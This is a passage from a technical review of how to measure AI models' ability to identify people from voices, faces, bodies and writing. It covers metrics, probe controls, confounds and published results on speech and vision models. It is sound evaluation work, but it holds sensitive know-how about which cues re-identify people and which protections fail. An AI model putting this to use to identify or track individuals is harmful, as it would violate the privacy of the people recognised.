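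Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites measurements on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which rank-1 accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the gallery's size. A score from a small gallery therefore overstates how well a model would do in a large one.

In practice, the person being searched for may not be in the gallery. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that every such search ends in a false match unless a threshold rejects the top result. An open-set test includes searches for people the tester left out of the gallery. Its two scores are the share of searches for absent people that return anyone, and the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. In *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018), most of the people in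 the search images were absent from the gallery, as they would be if police searched street footage for a short list of suspects.

Rare matches also make plain accuracy misleading. Li and colleagues used a list of 348,430 pairs of clips from CN-Celeb, a Chinese speech dataset, in which 99.49% of the pairs had different speakers. A program that always answered "no" would score 99.49%. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 89.72%, and a version trained to compare speakers scored only 34.89%. The training had made the model better at ranking the pairs, cutting its equal error rate (EER) from 31.93% to 16.74%, but the trained version answered "yes" far too often.

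Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, so always answering "no" scores only 50%. The original model scores 62% and the trained one 67%.

Speaker-recognition researchers also report a minimum detection cost, which weights the two errors by how common true matches are expected to be. If the tester assumes that 1% of pairs match and that both errors are equally serious, a cost of 1 means that no threshold beats always answering "no". Qwen2.5-Omni had a cost of 1.000 even on the standard list, where its EER was 32%. It could tell speakers apart to some extent, but not well enough to be useful if only 1% of pairs matched.

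### Scores for naming

Open-world naming accuracy, the share of samples whose author a model names correctly without a list, depends on what counts as correct. Claude Fable 5.2 named 55.5% of the conference reviewers when Desai and colleagues accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and 50.2% when they required an exact match. For research papers they accepted any co-author, which makes the task easier. A closed-set score may have a ceiling if the list is incomplete. Some reviewers had opted out of the public list, so even a perfect model could have scored only 84.1%. Fable 5.2's 76.1% was about nine-tenths of that maximum.

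Accuracy alone doesn't tell a user which answers to trust. If the model states its confidence, the tester can also report how often that confidence reaches a threshold and the precision above it, which is the share of answers at or above the threshold that are right. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers on recently published texts, and 87% of those answers were right. It therefore named about 22% of the writers correctly with at least that much confidence, compared with 27% at any confidence. Each model needs its own threshold. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

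Repeating the test shows whether individual answers are stable. Over five runs on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the model gave the same username every time for only 32.6% of the comments. It was right every time for 25% of the comments. So when all five answers agreed, they were right about three-quarters of the time, and someone without the answer key could use that agreement to judge which answers are likely to be right.

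### What the probe learned by itself

Because a probe is trained on labels, its score may partly reflect what it learned from them. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using representations from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, which probes could solve only by memorising, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

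| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorising with little loss in performance on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

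A similar control for voices would give each recording session a random speaker label, so that one person's sessions fall under different labels. A probe that does well on this control can recognise individual sessions, and may be doing so on the real task too. The simplest protection is to test the probe on sessions that were not used to train it, so that it cannot rely on memorised sessions.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random labels make an unnatural task for which the best strategy is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This count includes the effort of learning the task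 as well as the final errors, so a powerful probe gains less from memorising.

Shuffling the real labels at random is a cruder check. Accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the test procedure has a fault. The tester can also shuffle labels only among examples that share a suspected confound, something other than identity that could produce right answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for language models, shuffling labels only among representations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. To check for a microphone's effect, a tester could shuffle speaker labels among clips from the same microphone. A probe trained on the real labels should then do better than one trained on the shuffled ones.

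Some of what a probe finds may come from the input rather than from training. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) notes that researchers have read substantial information from networks with random weights. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran speaker probes on six trained speech models and two untrained networks. The later layers of two trained models did worse than the untrained networks. Comparing a trained model with an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much the training added. The source of the information may not matter for privacy, because anyone who receives the representations can read the identity from them either way.

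Simple features, such as pitch for voices, average colour for photographs and word counts for texts, also make a useful baseline. Zhou and colleagues classified about 100 speakers from narrow bands of sound with over 40% accuracy. The length and loudness of a clip alone gave 5% to 6%, and shuffled labels gave about 1%.

### How much identity contributes

Ordinary probes can show that identity is readable from a representation, but not how much of the representation it accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the direction with what they call an encoding probe, which predicts the representation from known facts about the audio, including its acoustic properties, the speech sounds, the words and the speaker's label. The score is the fraction of variance left unexplained, calculated as the squared prediction error divided by the total variance of the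 representation. The tester then removes one group of facts, refits the probe and measures how much the unexplained variance rises.

An ordinary linear probe identified speakers from wav2vec 2.0's representations with a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. But removing the speaker labels from the encoding probe made less difference than removing the acoustic properties or the speech sounds. This may be partly because the acoustic properties include the pitch and resonances of the voice, which differ between speakers, so removing the labels measures only what they add to those properties. After the model was fine-tuned to identify speakers, the labels accounted for nearly all of the variance in the upper layers.

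The encoding probe used here is linear, and its results depend on which facts the tester includes and how fully each group of facts describes the audio. A small contribution from identity doesn't show that privacy is protected, because identity can take up little of a representation and still be easy to read. To test whether someone could extract it, an auditor needs the ordinary probe.

### Confounds

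| Confound | How it produces right answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text seen in training | The model recalls the text along with its byline | Private texts, or texts published after the model's release |
| Topic | Few people write about the subject | Ask for likely names from keywords alone; compare authors who share a topic |
| Recording channel | Clips from one session share a microphone and a room | Same-speaker pairs from different sessions; different-speaker pairs from the same equipment |
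| Clothing | The same coat appears in both images | Same-person pairs in different clothes; different people dressed alike |
| Background | Both images show the same room or street | Change or mask the background |
| Captions and metadata | A name badge, filename or GPS tag contains the answer | Remove the metadata and crop or cover visible text |
| Account details in the prompt | An app tells the model who its user is | Use a programming interface with nothing else in the prompt |

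Texts published after a model's release are a safer test than texts published after its stated knowledge cutoff, because the cutoff generally covers only the first stage of training, as Desai and colleagues note. Their recent texts all postdate the release of Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out after they had finished collecting, so for that model the texts are only guaranteed to postdate its cutoff. To control for topic, they gave Opus 5.5 only keywords from each paper and asked which researchers work on the problem. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers, compared with 76% when it had the full text and was asked who wrote it.

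A model's representations can clearly reflect recording conditions. In *S-JEPA*, a linear probe on HuBERT correctly identified which audiobook chapter a clip came from 88.2% of the time. The same person often reads every chapter of a book, so the probe was probably using the sound of the recording or changes in how the person read, as well as the voice. *SSPS* (2025) attributes a similar problem in contrastive speech models to training pairs cut from the same recording, which share a channel as well as a voice.

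In images, clothing can matter as much as build for identifying a person. *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020) reports that the scores of neural networks fell by about 30% to 50% when people changed clothes between cameras, though the cameras differed too. The effect of the background is harder to isolate. *Person Re-Identification* (2022) found that masking the background lowered the scores of every model tested, but a faulty mask may also cut off parts of the body. Photographing the same people in several places avoids that problem.

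The most informative pairs are those in which a confound such as clothing suggests the wrong answer, for example one person in two different coats and two people in the same coat. A model that relies on clothing will score below chance on these pairs, but it would look like a weak recogniser of people if the test only varied clothing at random.

Testers can easily overlook account details, because an app may add them to the prompt without showing them. In an early run, Desai and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to give a model a text written by the account's owner, and the model quoted the owner's email address in its answer. They ran their main tests through programming interfaces instead. A tester who tries a chatbot on their own unpublished writing while logged in under their own name may have the same problem.

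## Testing for speaker recognition

Speech researchers usually regard speaker recognition as a useful skill rather than a privacy risk, so they have published many measurements of it. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) included it in *SUPERB*, a standard benchmark for self-supervised speech models. They froze each model, took a weighted average of its layers' outputs and trained a small component on top for each of ten tasks. For speaker identification, this component was a linear classifier trained to pick the speaker from the 1,251 celebrities in VoxCeleb1, a collection of interview clips.

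The classifier was right 90.3% of the time with the large version of HuBERT and 86.1% with the large version of wav2vec 2.0. With filterbank features, which record only the energy in each frequency band, it did no better than guessing. Those features contain information about the speaker, but a linear classifier cannot extract it from their average. For the benchmark's verification task, where the test pairs may come from people absent from the training data, Yang and colleagues trained a deeper network instead of a linear classifier. With this network, filterbank features had an equal error rate (EER) of 9.56%, lower than that of five of the 14 self-supervised models.

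Models can also rank differently on the two tasks. HuBERT's large version was more accurate than its base version at identification (90.3% against 81.4%) but had a higher error rate at verification (5.98% against 5.11%). High accuracy at identifying known speakers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model can tell whether two recordings of unfamiliar voices come from the same person.

### How the main models learn

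The three models tested most often, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, share a basic design. Convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Then 12 or more transformer layers combine each vector with information from the rest of the recording. Training hides some positions, and for each one the model has to choose the right code, which stands for a type of sound. The loss has the same form as the contrastive loss given earlier. The score for each candidate code is the cosine similarity between the model's output and the code's vector, divided by a constant.

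The models differ in where the codes and candidates come from. In *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), the codes are clusters that stay fixed during a round of training, and every cluster is a candidate. The first round used 100 clusters, and the loss applied only to the hidden stretches. wav2vec 2.0 learns its codes during training. Its candidates are the right code and 100 others from hidden positions in the same recording, so they usually come from the same speaker.

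WavLM's training was less purely generic. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed part of a second recording into 20% of the base version's training clips. They also altered 20% of the clips for the versions trained on more audio, but added background noise instead of a second voice to about a tenth of those. The overlap always covers less than half of the clip, so it is clear which speaker's codes the model should predict. *Speech separation with large-scale self-supervised learning* (2022) credits this step with making WavLM better at distinguishing speakers.

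However, Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained a version of WavLM without the mixing, and its speaker identification accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 84.4%. The EER rose slightly, from 4.69% to 4.91%. The largest effect was on diarization (working out who spoke when), where the error rate rose from 4.55% to 6.03%. The mixing seems mainly to help the model handle overlapping voices.

### Twenty speakers, layer by layer

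Zhou and colleagues looked for speaker information in both the sound itself and the models' representations. Their main test of the representations used recordings of 20 speakers from AISHELL-1, a Mandarin speech collection. They averaged each layer's representation over a clip and trained a small classifier to identify the speaker, which guessing would get right 5% of the time. They also compressed the best layer's representation to 32, 16 and 8 numbers.

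| Model | Best layer | Last layer | 32 numbers | 16 numbers | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 99.8% (layer 1) | 94.8% (layer 12) | 99.8% | 98.3% | 85.3% |
| HuBERT | 99.5% (layer 5) | 95.3% (layer 12) | 99.0% | 93.8% | 69.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 99.3% (layer 1) | 95.0% (layer 12) | 99.0% | 95.8% | 82.2% |
| Whisper | 97.5% (layer 3) | 92.0% (layer 6) | 96.5% | 90.2% | 74.5% |

These results show that speakers are easy to identify from the representations of every model, including Whisper, which learned from transcripts, and that information about the voice takes up little of each representation. They do not show that the models could identify one person among many. Three properties with three distinguishable levels each, such as low, medium and high pitch, give 27 combinations, which could be enough to tell 20 people apart. With so few speakers, most scores are also too close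 to 100% to rank the models. When the same researchers tested WavLM on 98 speakers, accuracy in the last layers fell to about 76%.

The classifier also learned from labelled clips of the same 20 people it was tested on, so the test doesn't directly measure how well it recognizes strangers. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading such scores as verification performance. Tang and Groh used self-supervised models to compare strangers' voices by cosine similarity and found equal error rates of 26% to 32%, which shows how large the difference between the two kinds of test can be.

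The study reports controls using shuffled labels and the length and loudness of clips for its frequency-band classifiers, but not for its tests of the layers. Length and loudness probably explain little of the layer results, since they were of little use on their own in the frequency-band tests. The lack of a comparison with untrained networks is a bigger gap. WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 did best at layer 1, close to the input, so much of the information may come straight from the sound rather than from training.

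Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of the sound matter for speaker recognition by swapping components of recordings between speakers. They measured similarity to the original speaker with ECAPA-TDNN, a network built for speaker recognition. When they kept a speaker's vocal-tract resonances and replaced the pitch, the recording retained 79.3% of its similarity to that speaker. It retained 26.2% when they kept the pitch and replaced the resonances.

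Changes in how people speak made recognition harder, though rarely impossible. A classifier tested on an emotion missing from its training data identified the correct speaker among 91 actors 89.2% of the time on average, but only 75.4% of the time when that emotion was anger. Another classifier, trained on 100 Japanese speakers reading aloud, identified the correct person in 23.7% of clips of the same people singing.

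### Speaker information in tokens

Some speech systems replace continuous representations with tokens, which are numbers from a fixed list. Zhou and colleagues tested whether information about the voice survives this step by grouping HuBERT's representations into k clusters, counting how often each cluster occurred in a clip, and training a classifier on the counts alone.

| HuBERT layer | 50 clusters | 200 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
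|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 43.0% | 75.3% | 96.2% |
| 12 | 40.7% | 68.3% | 84.2% |

Even with the coarsest tokens, accuracy was far above the 5% expected from guessing. Using more clusters reveals more about the speaker, probably because a large set can include separate clusters for the same vowel in a deep voice and a high one. The token counts don't include order, so a classifier that used it might do better still.

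This result also supports the idea that HuBERT learns about voices because its training targets depend on them. In its second round of training, HuBERT predicts 500 clusters from layer 6 of the first-round model. The classifier identified the right speaker 87.3% of the time when given 500 clusters from layer 6 of the finished model, so the training targets may carry a similar amount of speaker information.

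EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, produces tokens in stages, each encoding what the previous stages missed. The best single stage gave 67.2%, and combining stages raised this to only about 69%. HuBERT's larger token sets revealed more about the speaker. But EnCodec has to preserve the voice to reproduce the recording, so the speaker information may lie in the order or combination of its tokens, which simple counts don't capture.

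### More speakers, and the problem of recording conditions

Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, tested 11 models on 1,327 speakers. They averaged each layer's output over a clip and trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units to identify the speaker from that average. On about 23,600 validation clips, the base versions of the models reached 77% to 84% accuracy at their best layers, and the larger versions reached 95% to 99%. A test with only 20 speakers would hide most of this difference, because every base model scores almost perfectly on it.

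WavLM Large did best, with 98.7% at layer 3, while the best of five dedicated speaker-recognition models scored 98.4% on the same clips. Despite these scores, the frozen general model probably still lags behind systems built for the job. Chiu and colleagues divided the data by clip, so the classifier may have been trained and tested on clips from the same recording session. They also combined seven speech collections, and the sound of each collection could narrow down the possible speakers.

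There is direct evidence that models pick up such differences. In the thesis *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans*, Elbanna (2023) applied HuBERT to clips from three collections of clean speech. Its representations of the speakers clustered by collection, except for those from LibriSpeech, whose volunteers record audiobooks with their own equipment. Elbanna attributes the clustering to the microphone setup.

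### Models and human listeners

Elbanna also compared the models with people. On VoxCeleb1, a linear classifier using HuBERT's best layer reached 89.7%, averaged over speakers, more than 40 points higher than with standard acoustic features. Playing the clips backwards preserves their frequencies but disrupts the order of the speech sounds. With both HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, a classifier trained on normal speech did clearly worse on reversed speech, so the models' representations of a voice depend partly on how the speech changes over time.

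In the listening test, 105 people heard 100 pairs of three-second clips and judged whether both clips in each pair came from the same speaker. They were right 78.2% of the time. Their accuracy on a pair had little or no relation to the distance between HuBERT's representations of the two clips, and Elbanna concluded that simple distances do not capture how people or models tell voices apart.

The choice of pairs weakens this conclusion. To make the test hard, Elbanna selected same-speaker pairs that HuBERT placed far apart and different-speaker pairs that it placed close together. This narrowed the range of distances, which makes any correlation harder to detect. It also makes the listeners' score of 78.2% a poor guide to their performance on ordinary pairs. Small networks trained to compare clips using representations from two other self-supervised models matched the listeners' pattern of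 successes better than the distances did.

People can also miss information that a machine can use. Zhou and colleagues asked 45 listeners to rate how similar two voices sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairs of full recordings averaged 4.44 when the speaker was the same and 2.29 when the speakers were different. When they removed everything below 8 kHz, the same-speaker pairs averaged only 1.24. Yet a small classifier picked the right one of 100 English speakers 50.1% of the time from sound between 20 and 24 kHz, which most adults cannot hear. This result does not apply to WavLM, which discards everything above 8 kHz, but it shows that listening to a recording is not a reliable way to check whether it still identifies the speaker.

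### Where the information sits

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater tested whether models represent speakers and speech sounds along different directions. They averaged the representations of each of 40 speakers and found the directions in which these averages varied most, then did the same for 39 speech sounds. They measured the overlap between directions on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In the largest of their three models, the top 20 speaker directions had an average overlap of only 0.13 with their closest speech-sound directions.

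Deleting the speaker directions confirmed the separation between speaker and speech-sound information. A linear probe's error rate rose from 0.45% to 82.3% for identifying speakers but barely changed for identifying speech sounds, from 25.2% to 25.4%. The models tested were older ones that predict upcoming audio, but Gubian and colleagues later found a similar separation in wav2vec 2.0 models.

Speech sounds also accounted for far more of the variation than speakers did. This may help explain why a trained probe can succeed where cosine similarity fails. Suppose speech content makes up 95% of a representation's squared length and the voice makes up 5%, in perpendicular directions. Two clips of the same speaker have identical voice parts, and their content parts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their overall similarity is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81. Two clips of different speakers have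 unrelated voice parts but more similar content, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, so their overall similarity is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855. Cosine similarity therefore ranks the wrong pair higher. A probe that has learned which directions hold the voice would get both pairs right.

Speaker information is also unevenly spread over time. Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, cut HuBERT's representation of each VoxCeleb clip into ten pieces and let a classifier learn how much weight to give each. The classifier relied most on the last piece, which contained the most silence, and still did so when they shuffled the pieces of audio.

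They then inserted a silence a tenth as long as the clip. From the silent piece alone, a classifier identified the speaker correctly 49.9% of the time when the silence came first and 53.6% when it came last, compared with 34% to 43% for the other pieces. With the silence first, accuracy on most of the spoken pieces was also lower than in the original clips, so the model may have moved some speaker information into the silence. Transformer layers let every position draw on the others, and a silent position has no speech to represent, so it may have room for information about the whole recording.

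Testers who trim pauses can make a model look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues left silent stretches out of their analysis, as did Shen and colleagues, so both may have missed some speaker information. Adding a short silence raised HuBERT's identification accuracy from 80.7% to 82.4% with no change to the model.

Some individual directions have a recognisable meaning. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper averaged the features from layer 6 of WavLM Large over each clip, then found the directions of greatest variance (*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, 2026). The first tracked pitch and gender, and the second tracked loudness and speaking rate. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar link to pitch and gender after separating speaker information from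 content.

To test whether the first direction controls pitch or only correlates with it, Janse van Rensburg and colleagues shifted WavLM's representations along it and turned the result back into sound. The average pitch moved between 100 and 300 Hz, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels. Other properties, such as small irregularities in pitch, did not change predictably when the representations were shifted along their own directions. The correlations come from only ten speakers, and the study did not test whether such shifts would hide who is speaking. Changing the pitch alone may do little to hide the speaker, since ECAPA-TDNN depended much more on the resonances.

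### Frozen models and dedicated systems

VoxCeleb allows a rough comparison between general models and systems built for speaker recognition. The table gives equal error rates on VoxCeleb1 test pairs.

| System | Training for speaker recognition | EER |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base, frozen | Added network, with speaker labels | 5.11% |
| WavLM Large, frozen | Added network, with speaker labels | 3.77% |
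| ECAPA-TDNN trained with DINO | Whole network, without speaker labels | 2.82% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Whole network, with speaker labels | 1.01% to 1.34% |
| WavLM Large, fine-tuned, with ECAPA-TDNN on top | Both networks, with speaker labels | 0.62% |

The DINO figure comes from *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026), a review of methods that learn to recognise speakers without labels. DINO is self-supervised, but its purpose here is speaker recognition, so its result is not an example of generic training producing an ability by accident.

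Differences in training data explain part of the gap between the frozen models and ECAPA-TDNN. SUPERB allows only VoxCeleb1 for training the added network and no artificial noise, while Chen, Wang and colleagues trained their own ECAPA-TDNN systems with added noise and echo. Fine-tuning also makes a large difference. Further tuning and score adjustments lowered WavLM Large's EER to 0.38%, well below that of ECAPA-TDNN on filterbank features. How a system combines the layers matters too. *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification* (2025) replaced the usual weighted average and cut the EER on VoxCeleb's hardest list by 14% to 40% compared with an earlier method of similar size.

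Frozen or lightly tuned models can do much worse under harder conditions. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) describes an entry to a challenge on matching speakers across languages. The team tried WavLM both frozen and with its top three layers retrained. Equal error rates ranged from 28.5% down to 16.3%, or 14.7% after normalising the scores, while a dedicated network reached 2.7%. Retraining the top layers may have been a poor choice, because those layers tend to hold the least speaker information in WavLM.

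A frozen model is weak at recognizing speakers, but it is a good starting point for building a strong speaker-recognition system. An auditor of a model with public weights should report its performance both before and after fine-tuning, because anyone with labelled recordings can fine-tune the model.

### Disagreement over the late layers

Researchers long agreed that speaker information fades towards the last layers of a speech model. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) describes lower layers as encoding the speaker and higher layers speech sounds and meaning, but newer results are mixed.

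| Study | Model | What it measured | Towards the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, 12 layers each | Accuracy on clip averages, 20 speakers | Falls from over 99% to about 95% |
| Elbanna | wav2vec 2.0 (24 layers), HuBERT (48 layers) | Accuracy on pooled clips, 100 speakers | Falls after peaks at layers 4 and 7 |
| Huo and Dunbar | HuBERT, 12 layers | Correlation with speaker identity | Highest at the end after one round of training, but drops there after two or three |
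| Shen and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0, 12 layers | Accuracy on single 20-millisecond positions | Rises after a dip in the middle |
| Chiu and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0, 24 layers | Accuracy on clip averages, 1,327 speakers | Best at layer 19 |

The number of training rounds explains part of the disagreement. wav2vec 2.0 is trained in only one round, and when Huo and Dunbar trained it for as long as two rounds of HuBERT, it still behaved like a first-round model. They suggest that the last layers convert abstract information back into whatever the targets require. First-round targets come directly from the sound, so the conversion may bring back details of the voice, whereas later targets come from representations that already favour speech sounds and words.

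This account fits the late rise that Shen and colleagues found in wav2vec 2.0, but not every result. Chiu and colleagues also saw speaker accuracy dip and recover in several other large models, while Huo and Dunbar tested only base versions. Elbanna found a fall in a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 where Chiu and colleagues found a late peak. These two studies used different recordings, classifiers and ways of combining the positions in a clip, and no study has yet varied these one at a time.

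The studies differ on which layer of a model holds the most speaker information, but none found a layer without any. Releasing only a model's final layer therefore does little to protect the people in the recordings.

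## Testing for recognition of faces and bodies

A model can recognise someone in a photograph or video by their face, build, coat or bag. A coat can change much sooner than a face, so a tester has to find out both how often the model is right and which of these features it relies on.

### Training without people

Police can use instance search to find every appearance of a particular object, such as a car, in hours of footage. In the experiment mentioned earlier, instance search models trained on data without people had to search for people. Nguyen and colleagues made two training sets for this experiment from YouTube-VIS, a collection of videos with an outline and an identity label for each object.

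| | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 92,941 | 92,954 |
| Different objects, including people | 3,308 | 3,304 |
| Different people | 1,792 | 0 |

The researchers removed randomly chosen objects other than people from the first set to make the sets equal in size. Any difference in results should therefore come from what the images show, not how many there are.

They cut each object out of its background before training. For each image, the loss has two parts, both using the cosine similarity s between that image and others in the batch:

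- for other images of the same object, (1/α) log(1 + Σ e^(−α(s − b)))
- for images of different objects, (1/β) log(1 + Σ e^(β(s − b)))

The first part of the loss falls as images of the same object become more alike, and the second falls as images of different objects become less alike. The constants α and β control how much the loss focuses on the hardest pairs, and b sets the boundary between similar and dissimilar pairs.

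Nguyen and colleagues used every person in the YouTube-VIS test videos as a query. They also used CUHK03 and Market-1501, two standard re-identification datasets with low-resolution images from several cameras. The table gives mean average precision (mAP).

| Network | YouTube-VIS, trained with people | YouTube-VIS, trained without | CUHK03, trained without | Market-1501, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
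| EVA-02 | 89.7% | 87.2% | 34.6% | 25.8% |
| CLIP | 88.7% | 86.8% | 33.8% | 23.5% |
| CAFormer | 85.9% | 82.5% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 23.4% | 21.6% |
| CLIP's architecture, trained from scratch | 79.7% | 78.4% | 19.6% | 17.7% |

Leaving people out cost only 1.3 to 3.4 points on YouTube-VIS. The largest loss on Market-1501 was 4.9 points, for EVA-02.

CLIP had already seen people, so the network trained from scratch gives better evidence. It did better than the original CLIP on three of the four collections: YouTube-VIS (78.4% against 68.3%), Market-1501 (17.7% against 14.7%) and OVIS, a set of videos with heavily overlapping objects (57.2% against 44.6%). The original CLIP did better only on CUHK03 (22.9% against 19.6%), so training to match objects usually helped more than having already seen people.

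The high scores on YouTube-VIS come from an easy task. The labels follow a person through a single video, so the matching images probably show the same clothes in similar light. The researchers also supplied accurate outlines, which a real system would have to produce. They did not compare the trained models with an untrained network or with average colours, so some of the 78.4% may not depend on learning.

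### What clothes and bags contribute

To see what the models relied on, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the CUHK03 test with parts of each image. The CLIP-based model trained without people scored 33.8% on whole figures and 25.6% on upper clothing alone. It scored 18.5% on bags, but that search probably covered fewer images because only some people carry one. It scored 13.0% even on a thin strip across the middle of the body.

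Upper clothing alone therefore gives about three-quarters of the full score. The cues overlap, so the remaining quarter does not necessarily come from the face or build. A model that could not see the jacket might identify the person by the trousers instead.

Clothing, hair colour, skin tone and build are soft cues. Each fits many people, but a combination may fit only one person in a day's footage. Earlier research cited in the study found that blurring faces does little to prevent this kind of matching. Changing clothes should prevent more of it, but the study did not test the same people in different outfits. Its results suggest that an object-search model could follow someone through a station, but do not show whether it could find them again the next week.

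### Other general models on the same benchmarks

Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, compared 11 models on nine re-identification collections. The table lists four of the models, again with mAP. CLIP-ReID was made for this task by fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images of pedestrians. The other three were not trained for it.

| Model | Learned from | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | CelebReID |
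|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ReID | Captions, then labelled pedestrians | 50.6% | 39.8% | 7.9% |
| SigLIP2 | Mainly captions | 6.0% | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| DINOv2, large | Images alone | 1.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| CLIP, large | Captions | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Balasubramanian concludes that models trained only on images do not work for re-identification without further training, and that training with language makes models more robust. The evidence for the second conclusion comes from SigLIP2. The larger DINOv2 model outscored all three versions of CLIP on eight of the nine collections, so training with captions alone does not explain SigLIP2's advantage. SigLIP2 was also trained on other tasks, such as describing parts of an image.

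CLIP's scores are suspiciously low. Market-1501 has about 20,000 gallery images of 751 people, so a random ordering would score about 0.2%, and CLIP barely beat that. Yet Nguyen and colleagues measured 14.7% for a CLIP model on the same collection, also without further training. They had removed the background, which may explain part of this roughly 30-fold difference, but probably not all of it. One of the set-ups may contain a fault. A tester who gets a score near chance should first run the same code on an easy collection to check that it can detect a known ability.

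Nguyen and colleagues' CLIP model, an object-search model never trained on people, scored 32.8% on the version of CUHK03 with automatically detected people. CLIP-ReID, a specialist model tested outside its own training data, scored 39.8%. If both sets of scores are right, the object-search model comes close to the specialist, but the comparison is rough because the studies prepared the images differently.

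SigLIP2 beat the specialist model, CLIP-ReID, on CelebReID, which contains press and street photographs of celebrities. Balasubramanian suggests that SigLIP2 had already seen these people in its training data. But the photographs also resemble the web images that SigLIP2 learned from, while CLIP-ReID learned from surveillance footage, and this difference could explain the result instead. Testing both models on photographs of unknown people in the same style would show which explanation is right.

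### Matching faces

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested face recognition in 41 general models by comparing their image representations with cosine similarity, without any training on faces. They reported the true match rate at a false match rate of 1%, so random guessing would score 1%.

The table covers three of the tests. LFW consists of ordinary web photos, AgeDB-30 has pairs of photos taken about 30 years apart, and CFP-FP compares a front view with a profile.

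| Model | Learned from | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | Captions | 96.8% | 20.8% | 64.7% |
| BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B) | Captions | 96.3% | 16.4% | 87.5% |
| CLIP-L/14, higher resolution | Captions | 91.7% | 21.0% | 86.2% |
| ALIGN | Captions | 50.7% | 3.8% | 28.0% |
| DINOv2, large | Images alone | 31.3% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| DINO | Images alone | 15.4% | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| SAM, huge | Outlines of objects | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

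The best caption-trained models missed few matches on LFW, but they missed nearly four in five on AgeDB-30, where the two photos in each pair are about 30 years apart. DINOv2 scored well above chance on LFW but close to chance on AgeDB-30.

These scores look weaker next to those of networks built to recognise faces. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with AdaFace and ArcFace, two networks trained on labelled faces. It used a much stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 0.01%. The LFW images were tested at three crops: 112 pixels wide (a tight crop of the face), 160 pixels, and 250 pixels (with hair, shoulders and background). The last column gives results for a collection of 50,000 people, all tightly cropped.

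| Model | LFW, 112 pixels | LFW, 160 pixels | LFW, 250 pixels | WebFace42M subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.1% | 99.3% | 77.3% | 99.3% |
| ArcFace | 98.9% | 99.1% | 32.9% | 98.7% |
| BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B) | 78.9% | 82.0% | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 65.0% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 32.6% |
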